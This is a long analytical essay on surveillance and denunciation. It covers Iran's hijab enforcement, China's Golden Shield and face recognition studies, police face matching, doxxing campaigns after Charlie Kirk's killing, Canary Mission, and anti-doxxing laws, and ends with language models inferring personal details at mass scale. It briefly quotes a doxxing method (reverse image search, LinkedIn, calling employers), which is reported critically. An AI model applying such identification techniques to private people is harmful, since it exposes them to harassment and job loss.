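Parliament had meanwhile drafted a harsher "hijab and chastity" law, with prison terms of up to ten years and fines of up to about $12,000. It would have given citizens and businesses more enforcement powers and expanded the use of surveillance technology. The law was due to take effect on 13 December 2024, but the Supreme National Security Council announced its suspension a day later. It was still suspended in August 2026, according to Powell (2026), *Tehran Prosecutor Ali Salehi orders Hijab In Iran enforcement in Tehran*. The older rules remain in force.

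Kaviani reports in *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* that by then uncovered hair was common and the patrols had largely disappeared from the streets, though unevenly across the country. AP described women in Tehran sitting in cafés in crop tops and dancing at street concerts. One woman in her thirties went to a government office without a scarf, though officials there had normally been strict.

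The authorities still punish people. They closed at least seven cafés and restaurants in Tehran on 19 July 2026 and ten cafés in South Khorasan province, according to CNN's *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab* (2026). In June a court sentenced the singer Parastoo Ahmadi and eight colleagues to 74 lashes each over a concert she had livestreamed with her hair uncovered. The authorities also blocked social media accounts. Closing a café takes one order and gives every other owner a reason to police his customers, whereas a million motorists have to be dealt with one by one. It is unclear whether the police still act on Nazer reports, since coverage from August and September 2026 concentrates on businesses and performers.

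Iran kept its ability to repress. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) cites an estimate of more than 7,000 deaths in the crackdown on nationwide protests that began in December 2025, against an official count of 3,117. But the war with the United States and Israel that began in February 2026 made the leadership anxious about unrest. Gholam Ali Haddad Adel, the Supreme Leader's father-in-law, said that wartime conditions prevented the state from acting on headscarves as it should. Hardliners still demand a clampdown, which could use the registers that connect plates and phones to names.

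For several years, the authorities could identify offenders far faster than they were willing to punish them. As more women defied the rule, each woman's risk of punishment fell. Defiance kept spreading, though easy identification probably slowed it, because a woman with a warning on her phone knows that the state has her name.

### What the Golden Shield added to repression

Iran is a single case, and the protests, the war and the technology all affected it at once. China provides a better test of whether surveillance technology replaces police work or leads to more of it, because its local governments adopted the same systems at different times.

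*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) starts from the problem that Kuran described: citizens who fear punishment hide what they think. A ruler who cannot tell determined opponents from mildly discontented people has to win broad public support, for example through welfare. If surveillance lets him identify the determined opponents, he can arrest them more easily and spend less on everyone else. Better information should therefore lead to more arrests and less welfare.

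The Golden Shield Project is a police surveillance system that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Its first phase built population databases, including one of people who might threaten stability, and connected them to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. When someone in that database books a train to Beijing to petition the government, the system alerts the police in his home area, who send officers to stop him. The second phase added street cameras and later face recognition.

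Xu used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change over time in counties without the system from the change in counties with it. If security spending rose by 30 per cent in counties with the system and 20 per cent in the others, Xu would attribute 10 percentage points of the rise to the system. The data for the first phase cover about 2,860 counties from 1994 to 2007. For the second phase, Xu counted political detentions from 2006 to 2017 and compared 660 pilot counties, where cameras came into service in 2008, 2010 or 2012, with the rest.

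Counties that were already becoming more repressive might also have adopted surveillance earlier, so Xu ran a second version of the analysis that controls for the previous year's repression. The two versions give an upper and a lower estimate of the effect.

| Outcome | Difference in differences | Controlling for the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on police, prosecutors and courts (first phase) | +11.6% | +3.6% |
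| Political detentions per county per year (second phase) | +0.095 | +0.084 |
| The same, without Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang | +0.109 | +0.042 |

The cameras were associated with about 63 more political detentions a year across all 660 pilot counties. This was a small increase in absolute terms but a large proportional one, because the average county had only 0.13 a year. The spending figures exclude the Golden Shield itself, which the central government mostly paid for, so the extra money went to the people and institutions that act on information.

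Welfare spending grew more slowly in counties with the system. The shortfall in welfare, education and agriculture together was about 60 per cent larger than the increase in security spending, so local governments were not just moving money from one budget to another. Grain output was also 4.7 per cent lower in the pilot counties than expected from the comparison with other counties, and cotton output was 12 per cent lower. Xu interprets this as a sign that farmers received less support. Although the analysis controls for population and local industry, the lower output might also mean that the pilot counties were urbanising faster than the others, in which case they may have differed in ways that affected arrests too.

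The evidence on the first phase covers only two years after the system was complete. The 40 or so prefectures that finished early had won an award from the ministry, which suggests that their police were keen, though spending in the two groups had followed similar paths before then. The detention data come from a US congressional commission's database of political prisoners, which lists only known cases. The gap between pilot and other counties had closed by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest or that people may have learned to hide, but could not test either explanation.

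### Face recognition and protest

Beraja and colleagues studied whether face recognition reduces unrest by matching 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news media reported in China between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records. The records covered almost three million contracts, including 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from face recognition companies.

Local governments bought more face recognition technology after unrest. A rise of one standard deviation in unrest increased purchases in the next quarter by about 0.2 standard deviations. This makes the effect of face recognition on unrest hard to measure, because a simple comparison would show the most unrest in the places with the most face recognition.

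The researchers therefore used the weather. Some conditions, such as thunder on a day when there is unrest elsewhere in China, make local unrest more or less likely, and the police cannot control them. A statistical procedure chose the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted unrest. The researchers then asked whether the same weather produced less unrest where the police already had more face recognition. In simplified form, the equation is

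unrest = β1 × AI stock + β2 × weather + β3 × (weather × AI stock) + controls + error

Here "AI stock" is the face recognition technology that local security agencies had bought up to the previous quarter, and "weather" is the amount of unrest predicted from weather conditions. A negative β3 means that the technology weakens the effect of the weather on unrest. The estimates were about 0.92 for β2 and −0.23 for β3, so a stock one standard deviation larger cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, for example from four extra incidents to three.

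Face recognition combined with high-resolution cameras cut the effect by more than half, but cameras alone did not. This fits the view that a picture of a protester is of little use to the police unless they can identify the person.

Face recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not significantly reduce the effect of the weather, so the result does not simply reflect well-run local governments that like new technology. Past unrest made no difference either. But the main result is only moderately strong statistically, and in the basic version it misses the usual 5 per cent threshold. The weather provided chance variation in the pressure for unrest, but the technology had no similar source of chance variation, and places that bought a lot of it may have taken other measures at the same time. Censorship might also have kept incidents out of the news, although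 the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently.

Police departments that bought face recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. Xu, by contrast, found that surveillance raised security spending. Both findings can be right, since software can replace some of the officers who patrol and watch while producing more names for others to question, detain and prosecute. But the studies differ in period, equipment and measure, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

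Neither study contradicts Pei's argument that China's surveillance depends more on labour and organisation than on face recognition. Beraja and colleagues do not think the country's stability rests mainly on AI. The studies' data end in 2017 and 2020, before the AI systems that Schneier warns about.

Digital surveillance may damage relations between people less than informants do. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) reports a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities, though students in China may be guarded when answering questions about surveillance. The results supported the idea that both kinds deter people from civic activity, but that digital surveillance is less likely to reduce trust in others, because no person intrudes on private life. Nazer probably lacks this advantage, since the driver who receives its message knows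 that a person reported her and wonders who it was.

### Cameras and face recognition in democracies

Democratic countries use much of the same equipment, mostly against crimes with victims, and courts and journalists can examine the results. Ring, an Amazon company, sells doorbell cameras and runs Neighbors, an app on which residents share footage and warnings about suspicious people. Until January 2024 American police could use the app to ask residents for recordings, and Ring later introduced a new service for such requests. In 2020 NBC News asked 40 police departments that worked with Ring what they had gained. Thirteen said the footage had led to no arrests, thirteen confirmed some, and most of the others did not know. Ring's plan to connect the new request service to Flock Safety, which makes number-plate readers, was abandoned in February 2026 after a public backlash.

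Police face recognition in public places now produces far fewer false alerts than it once did. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, South Wales Police's system produced 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 (93 per cent) were wrong. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police in London scanned more than three million faces and reported 962 arrests and ten false alerts. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. That number is too small to measure bias precisely, but it is a reason to keep checking for it. The figures do not show how many wanted people the system missed.

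In London an officer on the spot can compare the person with the photograph before acting, so a false alert usually delays someone for a few minutes. The danger is greater when detectives search a large database with a poor image. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after software matched a blurred picture from a shop's camera to his driving licence photograph. A security contractor then picked him out of a set of photographs, which seemed to confirm the match, but she had not witnessed the theft and had only seen the same shop video. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face recognition match. *The Washington Post* counted at least eight wrongful arrests after such matches in the United States by January 2025. That is few compared with the arrests in London,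 but nobody knows how many similar cases ended in a guilty plea or never became public.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited police from using real-time face recognition and other remote biometric identification in public places, except to search for particular victims, such as abducted or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Police may use these exceptions only in countries whose own laws allow it, and each use generally needs prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The article also bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras.

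Article 5 would stop European police from scanning a crowd for women without headscarves. Its rules on biometric identification do not cover number plates, SIM cards or reports typed in by passers-by, which Nazer and the Isfahan warnings relied on. Europeans would have to look to data protection law and the courts for protection against such a system.

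## Doxxing and campaigns to have people punished, 2000s to 2026

Doxxing means publishing someone's identity or private details without consent, usually to expose them to punishment or harassment. The accuser addresses the public directly, and anyone who reads the accusation can act on it. By contrast, a driver who receives one of Nazer's messages knows that the police sent it and will decide what happens to her car.

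Suppose Anna had photographed Mr Bell's hose and posted the picture with his name and workplace instead of ringing the town's tip line. No clerk would have sorted her complaint, and no inspector would have found the rain barrel. Strangers would have passed the picture on, and some would have telephoned Bell's employer. The employer has no duty to find out whether Bell broke the ban, and dismissing him may be the quickest way to stop the calls. The punishment also has no natural end, because each new reader of the post can start it again.

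### Human flesh searches and early measurements

Chinese internet users doxxed people on a large scale in the 2000s. They called the practice the "human flesh search" (*renrou sousuo*) because people did the searching. In 2006 a video of a woman crushing a kitten with her high heels spread online. Forum members pooled what they recognised and within days traced her to a hospital in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang, where she was a nurse. She and the man who had filmed her both lost their jobs.

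The next well-known target was Wang Fei, whose wife killed herself in Beijing in December 2007 and left a diary that blamed his affair. Readers published his address and employer and harassed his parents. A year later a Beijing court ruled that websites had violated his privacy and reputation, but awarded him less than 10,000 yuan. In 2008 internet users noticed the expensive cigarettes and watch of Zhou Jiugeng, a Nanjing housing official. Prosecutors investigated, and a court sentenced him to 11 years in prison for taking bribes. The searchers used much the same methods on all three people, but only in Zhou's case did anyone test the accusation before the main punishment.

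*Fifteen Minutes of Unwanted Fame* (2017), by Snyder, Doerfler and colleagues, was one of the first attempts to measure doxxing. The researchers trained software to recognise doxxing files among 1.7 million texts posted over about thirteen weeks to Pastebin, 4chan and 8chan, sites where people often shared such files. About 5,000 of the texts, or 0.3 per cent, were doxes. The people who wrote them most often gave justice or revenge as their reason, and they targeted men more often than women. Victims were more likely than other users to close their social media accounts, though less so after the platforms strengthened their filters against abuse.

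These figures are now out of date. They cover files that listed victims' details on a few anonymous sites, so they leave out the campaigns that became common later, in which an account with a large following posts a screenshot and names the person's employer.

### The campaign after Charlie Kirk's killing

On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University. Kirk had founded Turning Point USA, a youth movement influential in President Trump's party. Some people celebrated his death online, and many more criticised his views.

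Reuters' *The Charlie Kirk purge* reports that influencers on the right began collecting such posts about half an hour after Trump announced the death. By the end of the night, Libs of TikTok, an account run by the activist Chaya Raichik, had published or reposted the professional details of 37 people, and within a week it had named at least 134. Another influencer, Scott Presler, posted about 70 people. He asked his followers for submissions, received more than 2,700 replies to one message and told them he couldn't keep up.

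Finding a target's employer took little skill. Huo, Joffe-Block and Nguyen (2025), in *People are losing jobs due to social media posts about Charlie Kirk*, quote one influencer's instructions to download the profile picture, run a reverse image search, compare the result with LinkedIn, then call the employer and leave reviews on Google. Language models can now do much of this.

An anonymous website called Expose Charlie's Murderers tried to turn the effort into a permanent archive. *Online campaign to punish posters for Charlie Kirk messages* (Maruf, 2025) reported that the site claimed to have received nearly 30,000 submissions but displayed a few dozen. Most of the people shown did not seem to be calling for violence. One was a Canadian journalist who had written that she hoped Kirk would survive. The site took donations in cryptocurrency and disappeared within days.

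Many of the posts about Charlie Kirk had never been public. GBH's *People fired over Charlie Kirk posts get big payouts* (2026) describes Maria Ruhtenberg, a public defender in Iowa who wrote for her Facebook friends only and was reported to her employer by a friend she barely knew. OPB's *She posted about Charlie Kirk’s death. Within eight hours, she was fired* (2025) describes a woman who lost her job after commenting on an acquaintance's friends-only post. The first denouncer in such cases resembles the neighbour in the Gestapo files, who was close enough to hear the remark, and influencers became involved afterwards.

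### What officials did

Officials encouraged the campaign. Vice President JD Vance, hosting Kirk's podcast on 15 September, told listeners to "call them out, and, hell, call their employer". Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, invited the public to send him comments by foreigners, and his department later revoked six visas. School chiefs or governors in at least four states promised to revoke teachers' licences, according to Education Week (2026).

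At Clemson University in South Carolina, the climate scientist Joshua Bregy shared a post that condemned the shooting but objected to making Kirk a martyr. The university first promised to protect free speech. Then state lawmakers threatened its funding, Trump reposted a call to "Defund Clemson", and the university fired Bregy six days after the killing. Reuters found at least six other cases in which Republican officials threatened to withhold public money unless an institution dismissed a named critic.

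In Texas, education commissioner Mike Morath wrote to school superintendents urging them to report "reprehensible and inappropriate" posts by teachers. More than 350 complaints arrived, though they did not represent that many separate people (KTTZ, 2025). Morath later said some came from people "personally settling scores with others they don't like" (Texas Tribune, 2026). Bergemann's volunteer model predicts such score-settling when an authority invites accusations without offering a reward. By April 2026 his agency had dismissed all but two of the complaints, according to a *Texas Monthly* investigation reported by Baptist News Global.

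Two out of 350 is 0.6 per cent, but many more of the complaints were probably accurate in the sense that the teachers had written the posts. The agency closed the cases because the posts broke no rule or the evidence was too thin. Some school districts had already suspended or fired people. The teachers' union sued over Morath's letter, and in August 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case because he found that the letter created no new obligation to report anyone.

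### Reuters' count

By November 2025 Reuters had counted more than 600 people whom employers had fired, suspended, investigated or otherwise disciplined over comments on the killing of Charlie Kirk. Its reporters used court records, public statements, local news reports and interviews with two dozen of those punished. The people came from at least 45 states, and more than 350 worked in education.

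The total of 600 includes both a teacher who lost her career and one who answered questions for a week, so not all 600 people were dismissed. Reuters says the total is probably an undercount, because many employers disclose nothing and 21 federal agencies declined to give numbers or ignored the request. Teachers may be over-represented because school boards, unlike shops, act in public.

Reuters compares the Kirk total with 22 academics dismissed in 2020, the year of George Floyd's murder, and more than 160 people fired in 2024 over pro-Palestinian advocacy. Both earlier figures count only dismissals, while the Kirk total includes suspensions and investigations. The 2020 figure also covers only academics, so a fairer comparison is with the 50 academics and senior university administrators in the Kirk total. Still, hundreds of punishments in about two months is a fast pace, and senior officials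 had not backed the earlier waves so openly.

### The wrong people

Reuters found at least five cases in which people were blamed for somebody else's comments. Someone put a photograph of Cindy Rehberg, an associate principal in Elkhorn, Wisconsin, under another person's post, and an activist with nearly a million followers shared it. According to TMJ4's *Elkhorn associate principal speaks out after false Charlie Kirk post spreads online*, the school district logged more than 800 voicemails over the weekend. Rehberg had learned who Kirk was two days before the calls began. About 100 pupils stayed away on Monday. The district's technicians traced the comments to someone who did not work for the district. The activist deleted his posts and asked for better evidence with future tips, but did not apologise.

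*A Muslim Walmart worker says he was impersonated* (Roytburg, 2025) describes the case of Ali Nasrati, an IT specialist who said a fake account had used his name and his Instagram and LinkedIn photographs. Another account, with 180,000 followers, published the fake account's posts along with his workplace. Walmart suspended him with pay, and strangers texted him his home address with the message "we're on our way". The platform X found that the account exposing him had broken no rules. Its ban on publishing private information exempts details that are already public, such as an employer listed on LinkedIn.

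Others were targeted because their names, faces or clothes seemed to connect them to Charlie Kirk's killing. Rutherford County Schools (2025), a district in Tennessee, reported hate messages to an employee whose name was similar to that of the suspected gunman's mother. AFP (2025) described a 77-year-old retired banker in Toronto whose photographs users had matched to footage from the scene. Weeks later, a Turning Point spokesman linked the bloody T-shirts that eight Arizona teachers wore for Halloween to the killing, and the teachers received hundreds of threats. He then admitted that they had worn the same costumes a year earlier, before Kirk died, according to The Daily Beast's *Teachers flooded with threats over Halloween costumes wrongly linked to Charlie Kirk*.

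Five mistakes in 600 cases would be an error rate below 1 per cent, which is probably too low. The five are only the mistakes that journalists found, and the 600 may not include innocent people whose employers stood by them, as Rehberg's did. The figure also leaves out people whom the crowd identified correctly but whose posts it misread. Lauren Vaughn, a kindergarten assistant in South Carolina, quoted Kirk's remark that some gun deaths were worth it to keep the right to bear arms, and added "Thoughts and prayers". She says the prayer was sincere. Her school district thought the post appeared to endorse his murder, and she lost her job.

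### Employers as punishers

Most of those who called had no power to punish anyone, and the employers who could had seldom noticed the posts on their own. Private companies in the United States can usually dismiss people for what they say outside work. MacLellan (2025), in *Social media posts about Charlie Kirk’s death are baffling companies*, reported that many firings came without an investigation or even a conversation. Jonathan Segal, an employment lawyer she interviewed, advised that if a remark on its face encourages violence, keeping the employee may be riskier than dismissing them. Jeffrey Hirsch, a law professor quoted by Maruf, said that a flood of complaints is likely to push an employer to fire somebody even if they all come from one political side.

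Public employers have less freedom to punish employees for their speech, because the First Amendment restrains the state. McLaughlin (2025) explains in *Government Employees, Social Media, and the First Amendment (again)* that a public employee's speech can be protected if it concerns a matter of public interest and falls outside the person's duties. The court then weighs the speech against the disruption it causes at work. In 1987 the Supreme Court protected a government employee who had told her co-workers she was sorry that the attempt to assassinate President Reagan had failed.

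Because disruption can justify a dismissal under this test, organised callers can try to get someone dismissed by causing the disruption themselves. Lawyers call this the heckler's veto. Employers also exaggerated the disruption. A Florida wildlife agency told a court that it had received "hundreds of citizen contacts" about Brittney Brown, a biologist who had reposted a joke about Kirk. It could produce only dozens, and the court penalised the agency. In Ruhtenberg's case there was one complaint and one question from a news outlet.

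### Lawsuits and settlements

By May 2026 the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech organisation, knew of 14 federal lawsuits by public workers, according to Axios' *$2 million and counting paid out in Charlie Kirk settlements*. Fox 13 Seattle's *Tennessee university to pay professor $1.9M* (2026) reports the largest settlement, which came at the end of June, and GBH and Baptist News Global report most of the others.

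| Person | What happened | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Tamar Shirinian, professor, Tennessee | Fired after calling Kirk a "disgusting psychopath" | $1.9 million, job not restored |
| Larry Bushart, retired police officer, Tennessee | Jailed for 37 days over a meme quoting Trump | $835,000 |
| Darren Michael, professor, Tennessee | Fired for sharing a 2023 news headline | $500,000 and his job back |
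| Brittney Brown, biologist, Florida | Fired for reposting a satirical account | $485,000, job not restored |
| Michelle Mickens, teacher, Georgia | Disciplined by her school district | Nearly $300,000 |
| Suzanne Swierc, health educator, Indiana | Fired over a private Facebook post | $225,000, job not restored |
| Melisa Crook, teacher, Iowa | District moved to dismiss her | $145,000, resigned |
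| Maria Ruhtenberg, public defender, Iowa | Fired, then reinstated on appeal | $125,000 |

These eight settlements total about $4.5 million. They set no legal precedent, and several plaintiffs looked likely to lose at first. One judge refused to order Brown's immediate reinstatement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Scientist Fired for Kirk Post Loses First Court Bid for Rehiring* (2025), and another refused to lift Shirinian's suspension, according to Bloomberg Law's *Professor Fails in Bid to Pause Leave Over Charlie Kirk Comment* (2025).

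Some cases produced rulings, and these conflict. In South Dakota a judge found that an art professor's post calling Kirk a Nazi was protected because he wrote it at home, as a private citizen, about the murder of a public figure, according to AEI's *The Flawed Firing of a Public University Professor*. In Mississippi a judge dismissed a suit by Lauren Stokes, a university assistant who lost her job the day after an anonymous person copied her repost to a local Facebook page. She has appealed, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Lauren Stokes appealing dismissal of her lawsuit against the University of Mississippi*. In Florida a woman is suing the supervisor who fired her after an anonymous letter. The trial is set for June 2027, according to the ACLU of Florida, which represents her.

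Every case that GBH knew to have been resolved by June 2026 involved a public worker, so for private employees dismissal was usually the end of the matter. Public bodies paid the settlements, which cost the accusers nothing. Most of the people who had sent the screenshots stayed anonymous, and Brown still does not know who copied her post.

### For and against the punishments

Supporters argue that freedom of speech does not include freedom from its consequences, and that teachers, doctors and police officers hold positions of trust. Some posts strengthen this argument. A Virginia teacher wrote that she hoped Kirk had suffered, and another person wrote "One down, plenty to go". The chancellor who fired Shirinian pointed out that the murder took place on a campus much like her own and that the professor had mocked the grief of a widow and young children. A parent or patient who reads such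 a post may reasonably lose confidence in its writer. Turning Point defended private employers' right to dismiss people who gloated, but also said that every American has a right to disagree with Kirk respectfully.

The campaign did not keep to that distinction, and at least a dozen of those punished had explicitly condemned the shooting. Opponents also object to officials' involvement, because the Supreme Court held unanimously in 2024 that the government may not coerce private parties into punishing speech it dislikes. The Republican senator Ted Cruz warned that conservatives would regret giving the government that power. Critics in Texas also complained of uneven treatment, because the state's education agency sent no similar letter about posts on the shooting of two Democratic lawmakers in Minnesota.

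The case for the punishments is therefore strongest where an employer read the post, gave the person a hearing and judged that celebrating murder was incompatible with the job. It does little to justify dismissals made within hours or after a threat to an institution's budget.

### Volunteers who identified the January 6 rioters

People on the left have also exposed opponents. After Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, companies dismissed workers whom others recognised in pictures of the attack, including a man in Maryland who had worn his work badge inside the building. MacLellan notes that many progressives who welcomed such firings were appalled by the dismissals in 2025.

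The best-organised volunteers, known as the Sedition Hunters, collected thousands of hours of video and gave each unidentified rioter a nickname. Then they searched for the same face or jacket elsewhere, sometimes with commercial face recognition, and sent any name they found to the FBI. Their rule was not to publish names, partly because of early mistakes. In the first days after the riot, internet users accused a retired Chicago firefighter of throwing a fire extinguisher at police officers, but he had been at home in Illinois. The man who threw it was a retired firefighter from Pennsylvania.

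Denunciation also happened within families. Before the riot, Jackson Reffitt, a teenager in Texas, had contacted the FBI about his father's plans. His father, Guy Reffitt, became the first rioter to stand trial, and a judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison.

By January 2025 prosecutors had charged almost 1,600 people over the Capitol riot, and the volunteers said they had identified hundreds more whom the FBI never arrested. As in earlier systems of denunciation, there were too few staff to act on every report. This frustrated the volunteers, but the official process also protected people, because an agent, a prosecutor and usually a judge examined an identification before anyone was punished. Trump pardoned nearly all the convicted rioters on his first day back in office. The volunteers' work is still the best evidence that a crowd can identify strangers accurately when it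 hands its findings to someone who checks them, though the riot was unusually well filmed.

### Exposing immigration agents

In 2025 American immigration officers began making arrests in masks and often without visible names. The government said activists were threatening officers and their families. Opponents replied that people cannot complain about an officer they cannot identify. Dominick Skinner, an Irish activist living in the Netherlands, runs ICE List, a website that publishes officers' names. In January 2026 he said he had received the details of about 4,500 employees of the Department of Homeland Security.

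The philosopher David Douglas separates several kinds of doxxing, including removing someone's anonymity and revealing where to find them. A citizen can use an officer's name and badge number to file a complaint or a lawsuit, but a home address is mostly useful for going to the officer's house. In September 2025 federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged three women with following an agent home, livestreaming the journey and publishing his address.

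Activists also made mistakes. After an immigration officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, people used AI to invent the lower half of his masked face and wrongly identified him as Steve Grove. The publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune* and the owner of a gun shop in Missouri, who had similar names but no connection with the shooting, received angry messages.

### Canary Mission and the US government

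Canary Mission is an anonymous website that publishes profiles of students and academics whom it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. For years its profiles mainly threatened people's reputations and job prospects. In 2025 they became a source of leads for deportation, and a trial made the details public.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2025) described the process in its ruling of 30 September. In March 2025 leaders of the Department of Homeland Security told Peter Hatch, who headed an intelligence office in the department's investigative arm, to review the more than 5,000 people on the site. The office moved analysts from counterterrorism, counterintelligence and cybercrime units into a "Tiger Team". The analysts wrote reports on individuals, a second division summarised these for the State Department, and the State Department decided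 whether to revoke a visa or order a removal. Most of the names came from the site, and others came from senior officials and the website of Betar, a Zionist group.

Hatch's team wrote reports on fewer than 5 per cent of the 5,000, or fewer than 250 people. This percentage does not measure how often Canary Mission was wrong, because the team skipped US citizens, people it could not identify and people who had not attended a protest. The judge expressly made no finding on whether the site's profiles were true.

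The American Association of University Professors' *Plaintiffs’ Proposed Findings of Fact and Requested Rulings of Law* (2025), a filing by the side that sued, cites sworn testimony page by page. It attributes at least 75 per cent of the leads to Canary Mission. Hatch testified that analysts checked the site's claims independently. When pressed, he explained that if the site accused a student of writing an antisemitic article, they would confirm that the student had written it but would not judge whether it was antisemitic. In some cases they attached the whole profile to their report, as they did for Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student whom agents arrested in the street near Boston after she had co-written an article in her university's newspaper.

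Each office could thus treat the judgment as someone else's responsibility. The analysts left it to the next division, and the accusation came from an organisation whose members Hatch did not know. Nobody asked Öztürk for her side before the arrest, whereas Gestapo officers questioned Lorenz Nowaczyk's neighbours before deciding that a feud was behind the complaint.

The judge ruled that officials had pursued a policy of deporting people for pro-Palestinian speech and that the policy violated the First Amendment. In January 2026 he set the policy aside. The Knight Institute, whose lawyers brought the case, reports in *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* that the appeals court has suspended one part of his order and has not yet heard arguments.

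### Targets, harms and repeat harassment

There is less research on the harm doxxing does than the number of famous cases suggests. Chen, Cheung and Chan surveyed 2,120 secondary school pupils in Hong Kong and found that about one in ten had doxxed somebody, often as part of other bullying. Pupils who had been doxxed reported more depression, anxiety and stress. The survey also shows that many targets are schoolchildren whose cases never reach a newspaper. Because the pupils were surveyed only once, the study cannot show how much of their distress the doxxing caused.

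Most of the evidence on adults comes from interviews. Reuters spoke to a woman who received a call every minute for a day, and to at least two people who planned to sell their homes. Julie Strebe, a sheriff's deputy in a small Missouri town, lost her job, installed five cameras and now buys petrol only at night. Swierc was still looking for work and seeing a therapist nine months later. Ruhtenberg got her job back but no longer discusses politics on Facebook. Kimberly Hunt, who lost a job in Arizona, raised more than $88,000 online and said the experience had emboldened her. People who agree to an interview are probably bolder than those who refuse, and Huo and colleagues found that many refused out of fear.

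Harassment often comes in waves, and an official statement can start a new one. Stokes testified that she received death threats before the university's chancellor condemned her post and more afterwards. Her family's restaurant received a bomb threat two hours after his statement.

Permanent lists make it easier to target the same people repeatedly. Kirk's organisation has kept a Professor Watchlist since 2016, and people on it describe years of abuse. In 2023 one of the organisation's reporters confronted a listed Arizona professor on camera and shoved him to the ground. Similarly, a Canary Mission profile written to warn employers about a student could go unused for years before an immigration analyst opened it. No study has followed a large group of doxxed people long enough to show how often they are targeted again.

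### Laws against doxxing

Several governments have made doxxing a crime since 2021. Their laws differ mainly in what a prosecutor has to prove.

| | Hong Kong (2021) | Netherlands (2024) | Australia (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The offence | Disclosing personal data without consent, intending harm or reckless about it | Obtaining or spreading personal data in order to frighten someone, cause serious nuisance or seriously hinder their work | Publishing personal data in a way that reasonable people would find menacing or harassing |
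| Maximum prison term | 2 years, or 5 if harm results | 2 years | 6 years |
| Heavier penalty | | A third more if the victim is, for example, a minister, judge, police officer or journalist | 7 years if the motive is the victims' race, religion, sex or a similar trait |

Australia made doxxing a crime after activists published the details of about 600 Jewish writers, artists and academics from a private WhatsApp group. The offence depends on how a reasonable person would regard the publication, so a prosecutor need not prove what the publisher intended. The Dutch offence depends on the publisher's purpose. An influencer who posts a nurse's name and tells followers to ring her hospital might be trying to hinder her work, but he could say he only wanted to inform the public. Neither law would do much about a single anonymous complaint to an employer, because nothing is published.

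The Hong Kong law was a response to the protests of 2019, when protesters published the details of police officers and their families, and a site called HK Leaks did the same to protesters and journalists. That October, a court banned the publication of officers' details. The 2021 law formally protects everyone, and the first person imprisoned under it had exposed a former girlfriend. But it also allows the privacy commissioner to order the removal of material, including from foreign platforms, and it covers people who were only reckless about causing psychological harm. An industry group that included Google and Facebook warned that companies might stop offering services in the city.

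How far rules against doxxing can protect officials from scrutiny depends on who enforces them. In 2020 Hong Kong police arrested the journalist Bao Choy, who had used the vehicle register to trace cars linked to a mob attack on protesters and passengers at a railway station. Prosecutors did not need a doxxing law, because they could charge her under traffic law with making false statements to obtain the records. The city's highest court quashed her conviction in 2023.

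The Dutch law openly gives officials extra protection, but extends it to journalists as well. In the United States, Senator Marsha Blackburn introduced a bill in June 2025 that would protect only federal law enforcement officers, by punishing anyone who published an officer's name to obstruct an investigation or an immigration operation. Three months later Blackburn shared screenshots of a post about Kirk by a Tennessee assistant dean, whom the bill would not have covered, and called for her removal. The university fired her.

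## Language models that read and identify people, 2023 to 2026

The influencers who exposed Charlie Kirk's critics generally started from a name or a profile picture. People who wrote under a pseudonym and showed no face were safer, because identifying them took hours of skilled work. Since about 2023, software that interprets ordinary text has weakened that protection. It can also read what millions of people write, which no secret police had the resources to do before.

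### From word lists to reading

Older monitoring software checked messages against a list of forbidden words, and people learned to evade it. Chinese internet users replaced *hexie* ("harmonisation", a euphemism for censorship) with the word for "river crab", which sounds almost the same. Others put criticism of the authorities into images and turned them upside down. According to *AI in an iron grip*, an article by the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, Chinese internet companies employed thousands of people to catch what the filters missed.

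A large language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. Training also enables it to summarise a message, translate it or judge its tone. An official can therefore ask in plain language whether a post mocks the government, without listing the words it might use. The Insider reports that Chinese companies now leave most of this work to AI and keep people to train the systems and decide the hardest political cases. The article gives no error rates, so it is unclear how often the systems miss a joke or mistake an ordinary post for one.

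Models can also infer facts that a writer never stated. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich found that language models could often work out from Reddit users' comments where they lived, what work they did and how much they earned. Someone who mentions waiting to make a "hook turn", for instance, probably drives in Melbourne.

Ball (2026), who reported on the Snowden documents for *The Guardian*, argues in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that mass surveillance was always limited by how much people could read. The NSA collected far more than its staff could analyse, he writes, and the only success it could show Congress was catching one donation of $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabab. He thinks policy and budgets are now the only limits on total surveillance.

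### What it costs to read everyone

Companies that offer language models charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose 100 million people each write 1,500 tokens a day, or roughly 1,100 words, in messages and posts, for a total of 150 billion tokens. At $0.10 per million tokens, a model could read all of it for $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million a year. At 250 words a minute, the same job would take about 940,000 people reading eight hours every day, roughly ten times the Stasi's 1989 staff of about 91,000.

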